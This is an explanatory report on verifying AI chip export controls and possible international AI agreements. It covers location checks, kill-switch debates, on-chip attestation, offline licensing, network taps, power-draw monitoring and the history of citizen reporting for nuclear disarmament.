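Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. He did not mention the Chip Security Act.

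Nvidia already requires location checks voluntarily, but only for neoclouds, and it can change that requirement whenever it likes. A law would also cover other chip companies and buyers such as universities and manufacturers. It would require reports to BIS as well, so a company could not quietly keep selling to a good customer whose chips had disappeared.

### Backdoors and kill switches

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security, and a kill switch lets somebody disable the device remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against both in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that they would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. He distinguished them from optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

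Reber cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held keys that let law enforcement read the messages the chip encrypted. Security experts objected that this would make everyone's communications less secure.

The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replies that location verification works differently because it gives nobody a way to decrypt the customer's data. This is a good reply for ping-based checks, which reveal nothing about the customer's work. Any required software could have security flaws, but so could the rest of the software on a server.

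A kill switch would be much more dangerous than a ping-based location system. A hacker who got control of a ping-based system might learn where a hospital's chips were or make them appear to be missing, but one who got control of a kill switch could shut them down.

The committee's basic requirement, a way to verify diversion, does not call for a kill switch. The later study of stronger mechanisms is a more reasonable cause for concern. For that study, the 2025 bill told Commerce to consider ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function, which could include slowing or disabling them. The bill did not itself require any of these methods, but Commerce could then have required those it considered appropriate. Anyone who wants location checks without kill switches should want the final law to rule out remote disabling explicitly.

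Foster's plans may add to the concern. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to prove they had one before connecting. A chip that cannot connect without permission is fairly close to a chip with a kill switch, at least for a data centre that depends on a network.

The CAIS Action Fund also says that the location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This describes the 2025 bill better than the committee's version, which would also require companies to report chips that failed to confirm their location. Rehman notes that the committee's text would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks the record should be mandatory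 because it would help investigators now and could help verify a treaty later. A customer worried about American surveillance might see the record as a reason to buy elsewhere.

### China's questions and lost sales

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, and the regulator published no evidence of one. Reber's post appeared five days after the summons.

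The Chip Security Act was only a proposal then, and the H20 was probably too slow to fall under it. The episode shows that a proposed tracking requirement can cause political trouble for Nvidia even before it becomes law. It is weaker evidence that tracking would reduce Nvidia's sales in China. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks, but they also wanted to promote Chinese chips. In 2026, they withheld approval for large imports of the H200, although no law required that chip to report its location.

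How buyers in other countries would react matters more. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI. CSIS also asks whether the requirement would damage trust in American technology. A Gulf government, for example, might not want an American company to know when the government's chips go offline.

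That government would currently have few alternatives. American companies dominate the market, and a legal requirement would apply to all of them, so buyers could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD. They could switch to Huawei, but they would get slower chips and less familiar software. The risk will grow if Chinese chips improve and become available in larger numbers.

Supporters hope that location checks could increase exports. The bill's text suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. This makes sense for a country such as Malaysia, where BIS now requires licences because of the risk of diversion. If Malaysian buyers could show that their chips had not been moved, BIS would have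 less reason to delay the next order. But the checks alone would not oblige BIS to relax its controls, so a buyer could accept them and get nothing in return. Congress could make the offer more credible by giving verified buyers a faster licensing process.

### Inspections that smugglers can prepare for

The option to use inspections protects customers who have good reasons to keep their chips offline. The CAIS Action Fund cites data centres whose owners have cut them off from outside networks. An inspector can check such a site without connecting it to one.

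Rehman mainly criticizes the committee's text for calling for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A buyer that knows when an inspector is coming can remove incriminating equipment or bring in decoys, like the replica servers that the conspirators allegedly staged for inspections in the Super Micro case. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

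Even a few surprise visits make a long-running scheme risky. Suppose BIS visits a random 10 percent of buyers every three months. A buyer that has sent its chips to China has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a visit in the first quarter, but only a 43 percent chance of avoiding one for two years (0.9 to the eighth power). If BIS instead announced one visit a year, the buyer would face only two visits in that time and could prepare for both.

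Random visits would not help much against a front company that plans to close within weeks. To catch one, BIS would need an inspection soon after delivery or a daily ping-based check that would show if the chips never came online.

Commerce could require surprise visits through its regulations even if Congress leaves the text alone, because the word "periodic" does not rule them out. Surprise visits would be harder to carry out abroad, where BIS needs the host government's cooperation and each official who has to approve a visit could warn the buyer. Chip companies could avoid some of this difficulty by writing a right to inspect at short notice into their sales contracts. A buyer that refused an inspection would then risk losing its supplier, as Megaspeed did after it would not open some boxes for Nvidia.

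## What could other devices on or beside the chip verify?

An agreement to limit AI training would need evidence of what chips compute, which a location check can't provide. That evidence would also have to withstand tampering by a state.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers. Each is a set of methods that could in principle cover all four subgoals on its own.

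| Layer | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records that AI chips produce about their own work |
| Off-chip network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a data centre |
| Off-chip analog sensors | Physical measurements such as power use, combined with re-runs of declared jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions |
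| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications |

The first three layers depend on mostly unfinished technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They added that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology if the inspected country allows them.

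### Records signed by the chip

On-chip verification begins with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software controls what the chip does afterwards, so it could keep a reliable log of the chip's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot and attestation, based on keys fused into the chip at the factory.

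Nvidia's existing attestation covers only the firmware. A "workload certificate" would also describe the job. For a training run, the system software would record the code and data used and the model produced, and the chip would sign the record. To protect trade secrets, the record could contain hashes of the files instead of the files themselves. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

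If a lab declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations but the certificates for that model add up to 3 × 10²⁵, the declaration is false. If 2,000 of the lab's chips have no certificates for all of March, they were either idle or running something undeclared. The second check works only if the lab can't delete certificates or avoid creating them, so the system software would have to create one for every job.

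Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, could show whether a declared model follows the rules. Both sides inspect a test program and then supply encrypted data, such as the lab's model and the Verifier's test questions. The hardware lets only that program read the data, and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot is decent evidence that the procedure works when the parties cooperate, but not that it would withstand an attack by one of them.

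Developers have released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software. Nobody has yet solved the problem of recognising models and data that a Prover has disguised, for example by scrambling a model's weights before loading them.

The security of the chips is a bigger problem. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related features. Security can improve. iPhones, for example, are much harder to unlock than they were ten years ago. But AI chip companies have strong reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security.

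A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Because the same chip runs the job and produces the evidence, getting reliable evidence again could mean replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so replacing every insecure chip would now cost considerably more.

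A rival state would also have to trust the manufacturer. China would need to believe that Nvidia and TSMC had hidden nothing in the chip, and the United States would need to believe the logs of a Huawei-designed chip.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Signed logs don't help with a hidden data centre, because the Verifier never receives them. One proposed solution is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new permit. An "off" signal would not be enough, because the owner of a hidden chip could block it.

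Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one design. It puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip, and each block controls something essential, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. Licensing works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
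3. The authority signs the number if it approves of the chip's use, and the owner passes the signed licence back to the chip.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

The owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence is valid for only one random number. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since somebody could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device.

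The main version stores no secret on the chip. The blocks need only the authority's public key, so a smuggler who examined the chip in a laboratory would find nothing they could use to produce a licence. The smuggler would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of an H100.

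The blocks would have to be built into new chips, so they would not cover the millions already sold. A state with its own chip factories could also leave them out. Baker and colleagues therefore note that this kind of lock gives assurance only after somebody has found the factories and the older clusters, probably through less technical methods.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. It could help distinguish frontier training from answering text questions, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange updates to the model constantly, while a chip that only answers text questions needs to send and receive much less data.

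In the version Baker and colleagues describe, taps record a random sample of the traffic between racks, servers or individual chips. Trusted computers then check whether the declared job would have produced that traffic. Suppose an operator says that a cluster is running a chatbot. The Verifier picks a message recorded at 14:03, obtains the model and the inputs that supposedly produced it, and runs that step again. If the result doesn't match, or the message turns out to be a training update, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

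*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the Verifier only the hashes. The operator would store the original data and produce any part that the Verifier asked to check. A secure facility would then re-run the relevant jobs without showing the data to the Verifier.

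The Verifier would not need to check everything:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of random checks)

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

The device reduces the need for trust by letting each side watch the other's components. A passive splitter sends a copy of the light in the optical fibre to the operator, who can confirm that only the agreed hashes reach the Verifier. The device also uses random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

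However, a chatbot's answers could still carry secret information in small variations that a re-run would have to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these variations could carry 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable could remove most of the leak.

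A tap at the edge of the data centre also doesn't stop secret training. It is meant to catch the results as they leave, so it helps less if a government is willing to use the model inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for the internal network. They have not yet tested the edge tap in hardware, though other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at the speed of a data-centre link.

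Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of restricting the connections instead of analysing the traffic. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre, enough for text but not for the updates of a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but it would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication.

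### The FlexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put the monitoring next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and everything else. This processor can read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip and sign statements about them.

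The processors in a cluster could combine their records into a single statement, such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train", without revealing the exact number or the training data. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both the processor and the AI chip. If someone tried to open it, the enclosure would erase the signing keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

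Such a device would be well suited to detecting false declarations and undeclared jobs, but the computation may not reveal a job's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for security flaws in a computer system. The calculations could be identical whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Progress seems to have been slower, as Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to release its first design profile only in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. The hardest part is probably building an enclosure that resists tampering by a state, because the state could practise on as many devices as it liked.

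### From electricity to computation

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. A power meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on the operator's software, and every operation uses some energy:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the energy the chip uses for everything other than computing. If the Verifier knew the overhead and the energy per operation, it could calculate the total number of operations and compare it with the declared jobs.

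Unfortunately, the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the range on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. With 16-bit numbers, an operation took between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The overhead was between 60 and 101 watts.

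Suppose an operator declares 150 trillion operations per second, about half of what an A100 can do, and the meter shows 380 watts. Using those measurements, there are at least two explanations:

| | Honest operator | Cheating operator |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 150 trillion × 2.0 pJ = 300 W | 150 trillion × 1.1 pJ = 165 W |
| Overhead | 80 W | 60 W |
| Hidden work | None | 300 trillion × 0.51 pJ ≈ 155 W |
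| Meter reading | 380 W | 380 W |

The cheat does twice as much hidden work as declared work without changing the reading. The hidden operations use so few resources because they work on 8-bit numbers, which the A100 can also process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

This example overstates what the cheat can do, because the figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training. It also assumes the cheat gets the lowest energy use for everything at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. Their theoretical upper limit is 116 percent, which can exceed 100 because of the faster number format.

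The Verifier can lower that limit with further checks and assumptions:

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as two AI workloads tested | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 5.9% |

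Re-running the declared work helps only if the Verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which currently can't be observed reliably from outside. Without knowing the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100 percent. The last two reductions depend on assumptions about the cheat, which a determined state might be able to violate.

Kimpson and colleagues took these measurements with the chip's own energy counter and have not extended the calculation to a whole data centre. If the 5.9 percent figure applied to a cluster of 10,000 chips, an operator could still hide the work of 590 chips.

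### Recognising training from the current

The pattern of power use over time may be more informative than the total. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Using these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen.

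Training stands out mainly because of the short phase in which the chip updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising this phase. They tested a classifier on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed small updates into ordinary inference, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full training.

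Nvidia's built-in telemetry can distinguish training from inference about as well as an outside probe can, but the operator's own software reads it out. A cheating operator could record the telemetry from a legitimate job and replay it during a secret one. An outside probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

A classifier may still miss a disguise nobody has thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded what permitted work looks like on an H200 and had a monitor raise an alarm about anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

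The recording of permitted work is the weak point, because if the operator secretly trains a model while the Verifier is making it, the monitor treats training as normal. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss a run in which training and inference shared the chip. The monitor raised no extra false alarms that could have warned the Verifier, and it still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem.

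The Verifier would therefore need to know what the chip was doing during the recording. This is the original problem on a smaller scale, but inspectors could supervise a short recording much more easily than years of operation. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Nobody in either experiment repeatedly adjusted a disguise until it fooled the detector, as a state presumably would.

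Sensors also can't monitor a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes power, heat and network measurements among its monitoring methods, but according to the accompanying notes, these would provide only "some clues" about what a data centre is doing.

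### Why would a rival trust the device?

A monitoring device separate from the AI chip is easier to design for security, but the two countries may still not trust it. An American-made tap in a Chinese data centre might secretly copy models or contain a way to sabotage the network. The United States would worry that China had altered the tap to hide a violation.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design. The host could scan each device for additions, take some apart, and limit how much data the rest can send out. The Verifier could put the devices in sealed enclosures and inspect a random sample for tampering.

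Publishing a design may not expose a deliberate weakness, because a subtle one can look like an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They think a joint design would make sabotage of this kind harder, since each side would have to justify its choices to the other.

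If the American and Chinese sides can't work together, they could each supply a processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden function in the American processor would be useless unless the Chinese one had it too. But either side could lock the device by making its processor give a wrong answer.

A factory could still build a good design incorrectly. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one finished device in every thousand. The sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a chance of over 99 percent if there were 5,000. The examiners would then have to notice the change, which might be tiny. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available techniques for checking how a chip was made and finds that none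 provides enough protection by itself.

### Who can switch the chips off?

Offline licensing would give a kill switch to whoever controls the licences. A government could withhold them from a political opponent, or from another country during a trade dispute. Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of it could disable the chips permanently.

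Some FlexHEG designs pose the same danger even without formal licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it received a software update every three months or so. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by withholding one.

The main proposed safeguard is to involve several parties, but the details matter a great deal. Suppose five states each hold a signing key:

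| Signatures a licence needs | States that can keep a chip running | States that can stop it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Any one | All five together |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three |
| Five of five | All five together | Any one |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature version, because all the states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This protects well against abuse, but a state could sign licences for its own hidden data centre. Requiring all five signatures would prevent that but would let any one state shut down everyone else's chips. Requiring three would be a compromise, though an alliance of three states could still act against the other two.

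Baker and colleagues describe another option, in which the Prover issues its own licences from a few known chips and the Verifier monitors all communication with those chips. A hidden data centre would have to request licences from these chips, so the Verifier would detect it but could not switch it off. The Prover would need well-protected backups in case someone sabotaged the licensing chips.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could always allow small clusters, and jobs the authorities had already approved, to run. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute. The technically simplest safeguard is to leave out the off-switch and use the devices only for verification, but a state willing to be caught could then continue its violation.

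According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype that requires several states to approve a training run. It is also unsettled who would choose the signatories and what should happen to the chips if a signatory doesn't reply.

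## Where did the idea of citizens policing a disarmament treaty come from?

Two of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, whistleblower programmes and interviews, rely on people instead of instruments. Scientists proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, raised the idea in a 1946 essay on whether inspections could prevent an arms race, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop.

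More detailed proposals followed in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when governments were debating "general and complete disarmament" at the United Nations. Inspectors could not visit every factory, and their instruments were limited. Some researchers therefore wanted to look for evidence in what people knew, as Bansak (2012) explains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes this as seeking violations "in people, not in places".

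### From Bohn to Rotblat

The idea mainly takes the form of citizen reporting, in which members of the public tell an international body about suspected treaty breaches. Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) traces the idea to Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum for RAND in 1956, and Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University. The proposals differ in what they ask of citizens and what they offer in return.

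| Proposal | What citizens must or may do | Where they report | Protection or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohn (1956 memorandum, 1961 chapter) | Must report; keeping a violation secret is a crime | The treaty's control agency, through special telephone offices | Anonymity; financial and other rewards |
| Melman (1958) | Must report | The international inspectorate, by post | Automatic protection by the inspectorate, and help to move abroad |
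| Clark and Sohn (second edition, 1960) | Must report immediately | A UN Inspection Service | Rewards, asylum for informants and their families, and a ban on punishing them |
| Szilard (1961) | May report; national leaders explain why the treaty benefits them | Walk-in offices | $1 million, tax-free, and asylum |
| Rotblat (1993) | Have both a right and a duty to report | An international authority, probably under the UN | Protection in national law; expenses, but probably no reward |

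Bohn's version is the strictest. Every government that joined the treaty would have to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to conceal a violation from the control agency. It would also have to publicise these laws, and failure to do so would itself be a major violation. Inspectors could easily check whether a government had met these requirements, since a missing law or publicity campaign is much easier to spot than a hidden missile.

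Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, gives the most thought to how a report would reach the inspectors. He suggests the ordinary post, because the inspectors could test it. They would constantly send letters to their own published address from all over the country, and missing letters would suggest government interference. If the government stopped 5 percent of letters at random, 100 test letters would have a 99 percent chance of exposing it. A government could still open a letter, note who sent it and deliver it anyway. Melman recommends using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives in designing the test mail, presumably to reveal such tampering.

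Melman also wanted the treaty to guarantee the inspectors radio and television time and newspaper space. They would use it to explain the treaty to the public and to describe signs of a violation, such as a factory making gyroscopes far more precise than civilian products need.

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, wrote citizen reporting into a proposed revision of the UN Charter. Their text requires anyone with information about a violation to report it, and forbids governments from penalising informants "directly, or indirectly". It leaves the size of informants' rewards to the UN General Assembly.

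In Szilard's book *The Voice of the Dolphins*, the accused government would pay the informant $1 million (roughly $11 million today) and would get the money back if the information proved false. Unlike an award under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, this payment would not depend on a fine. But Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, finds it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to leave the country, if a hostile government objected.

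### Why the idea faded

In September 1960, a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force. Khrushchev replied that he would sign such a proposal "at any time". His reply is weak evidence of Soviet intentions, because no treaty was under consideration and the promise did not commit him to anything.

Interest faded later in the 1960s. Bansak attributes this to the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let governments watch each other's territory without anyone's help. The Princeton report adds that the United States was worried about spying.

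Portnoy tried to revive the idea in 1971 because satellites could not show how many warheads a missile held. The United States and the Soviet Union were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. He proposed a ban on these missiles that both countries would publish in their newspapers, with an address for reports. UN staff would sort the letters, and each country would compare those about the other with its own intelligence. He wanted citizen reporting to begin only as a supplement to conventional verification.

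### Rotblat's argument, step by step

Joseph Rotblat was a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and later helped found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He returned to citizen reporting after the Cold War, when he thought the abolition of nuclear weapons had become realistic, and introduced the term "societal verification". His argument has four steps:

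1. Instruments and inspectors can verify deep cuts, down to a few percent of existing arsenals, but not the complete absence of nuclear weapons.
2. A secret arsenal needs many specialists and complex facilities, so many people would know about it.
3. If the treaty and national law made reporting a right and a duty, enough of those people would report.
4. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation, so citizen reporting could close the gap that instruments leave.

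Rotblat argues convincingly that nuclear disarmament needs stricter verification than disarmament involving other weapons. He says that catching 90 to 95 percent of violations is generally acceptable for those, but a state that secretly kept only a few nuclear weapons could blackmail states that had given theirs up.

South Africa shows how hard it is to confirm that nothing is left after a country disarms. It decided in 1989 to end its nuclear programme and then destroyed its six weapons. It signed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1991, but the agency only concluded in 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017). South Africa was partly responsible for the delay because it took the weapons apart before admitting inspectors.

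The larger nuclear powers would be much harder to check. Mian and his colleagues put the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1,350 tonnes. If the records were wrong by 0.1 percent, 1.35 tonnes would be missing, enough for 54 bombs at 25 kg each, which is roughly the amount the IAEA uses for planning. An error of that size would matter far more under a treaty that bans all bombs than under one that allows each side 500.

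### How many people would know?

Melman estimated that a state cheating on the treaty would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a country the size of the United States or the Soviet Union. At 400,000 hours of labour per missile and 2,000 working hours a year, building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. He concluded that one person's defection could reveal the whole effort.

Portnoy accepts this for a treaty that limits each side to a large arsenal, because a cheater would have to build many extra weapons to gain an advantage. But he points out that "a small cabal of scientists and politicians" could evade a complete ban by building three or four suitcase-sized warheads. Keeping a few old warheads in a bunker might take even fewer people.

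Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, at least one report is almost certain. If 20 people know, the chance is only 18 percent.

Rotblat wants citizens to help mainly when the permitted number of weapons is zero, which is also when a state needs the fewest accomplices to cheat. This is a serious problem for his proposal. He would reply that even a small nuclear arsenal requires specialised skills and facilities, but this is more convincing for new weapons than for old ones. According to Mian and colleagues, a state starting again would first have to produce tens to hundreds of kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which makes early detection more likely. Citizen reporting would therefore probably be better at exposing a new weapons programme than a handful of warheads that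 a state never gave up.

People working on a secret project may also not know what it is for. Melman notes that many people in American industry made parts without being told their purpose, a practice that would suit a secret weapons programme. A machinist who makes one component of a missile may have nothing to report. Melman's published list of warning signs might help, though many components also have civilian uses.

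### Would a law make people report?

Rotblat's third step is mainly about loyalty. People who reveal military secrets to foreigners usually break the law and may regard themselves as traitors. If the treaty required every member to make reporting a legal duty, an informant would be obeying their own country's law. Rotblat thought this should also remove much of the stigma of informing.

Portnoy doubts that a legal duty would be enough. If a law requires people to report violations but their government's conduct signals that they should keep quiet, he expects most of them to do nothing, especially if the violation seems justified because circumstances have changed. He thinks people are more likely to report if they believe the treaty protects them and their country.

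The two views are compatible, because a law can remove one reason to stay silent, but an informant still needs a reason to speak. Rotblat hoped that education would supply one by creating a "loyalty to mankind". He argued that people already belong to larger and larger groups, from the family to the nation, and that the threat of nuclear war made it necessary to add one more. He thought scientists were closest to this loyalty because their work crosses borders. A government prepared to break the treaty might also ignore the law protecting informants, a danger Rotblat considered greatest in countries without democracy.

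He was less keen on paying for reports, writing that rewards might sometimes help but could also encourage false ones. To discourage hoaxes, he suggested ignoring all anonymous reports. Bohn's telephone offices were meant to allow such reports, and the rule would have excluded the anonymous tip that started the Singapore server case.

The last step in Rotblat's argument is that citizens could close the gap, which would require a high rate of reporting. If instruments catch 95 percent of violations and a treaty needs 99.5 percent, citizens would have to expose nine out of ten of the violations that instruments miss. Rotblat does not estimate the rate. He also assumes that most countries have already agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, that they trust each other enough to negotiate, and that the UN is strong enough to act on a report. Fewer governments would want to cheat under those conditions,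 so his argument is weakest in periods of hostility, when verification matters most.

### Scientists who watch their colleagues

Rotblat had a separate proposal for scientists and engineers that did not require anyone to have seen a violation. Organisations of scientists would keep a register of people with the skills to build nuclear weapons. The organisations would look for changes in where these people worked and what they published, including whether they suddenly stopped publishing.

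They would also watch for:

- new university projects without a proper justification
- the recruitment of more young scientists and engineers than a project's stated purpose requires
- large purchases of certain equipment and materials.

Noticing missing publications has a famous precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret, although he had no access to anyone inside the American programme, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

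However, people usually stop publishing for innocent reasons. In a register of 10,000 people, for example, 300 might stop each year because they retire, fall ill or move to industry. If a government recruited 20 others for a secret project, the watchdog would have 320 names to look into. The 20 would be easier to find if they all specialised in the same field and moved to the same town. But a careful government could leave them in their old jobs and have them continue to publish minor papers.

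The method also works only if secrecy is unusual. As long as thousands of physicists may lawfully work in secret, one more who stops publishing attracts no attention. Rotblat therefore wanted to close weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California and Chelyabinsk in Russia, or convert them to civilian work.

Rotblat called this monitoring "whistle blowing", but much of it needs no inside information. He believed a register would let scientists monitor one another without appearing to spy, though some of the people on it would probably think the monitoring looked like spying.

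### What people told pollsters in 1958

Rotblat relied on a poll from March 1958 as evidence that people would report violations. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, designed the poll for Melman's book and described it in a chapter. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its foreign affiliates interviewed people in five countries, and the newspaper Yomiuri did so in Japan.

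The interviewers asked three main questions:

1. Would you favour a worldwide organisation that made regular inspections to ensure that no nation makes nuclear bombs or missiles?
2. Would you favour making it each person's duty to report attempts to make them secretly?
3. If you knew that someone in your country was secretly attempting to make forbidden weapons, would you report it to the organisation's office there?

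| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

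Evan had expected support to fall from each question to the next, as the questions became more demanding. It did in four countries and nearly did in Japan, but it rose in the United States. The interviewees' comments suggest why. Some Americans opposed the inspection organisation because they thought the Russians couldn't be trusted, but many said people should obey the law once it existed. This gives some support to Rotblat's belief in a legal duty, at least for Americans.

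Evan also surveyed two groups in New York whose views he expected to differ. Of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons, 84 percent said they would report a violation, compared with 59 percent of 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were also more willing to report violations.

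### The scientists and engineers

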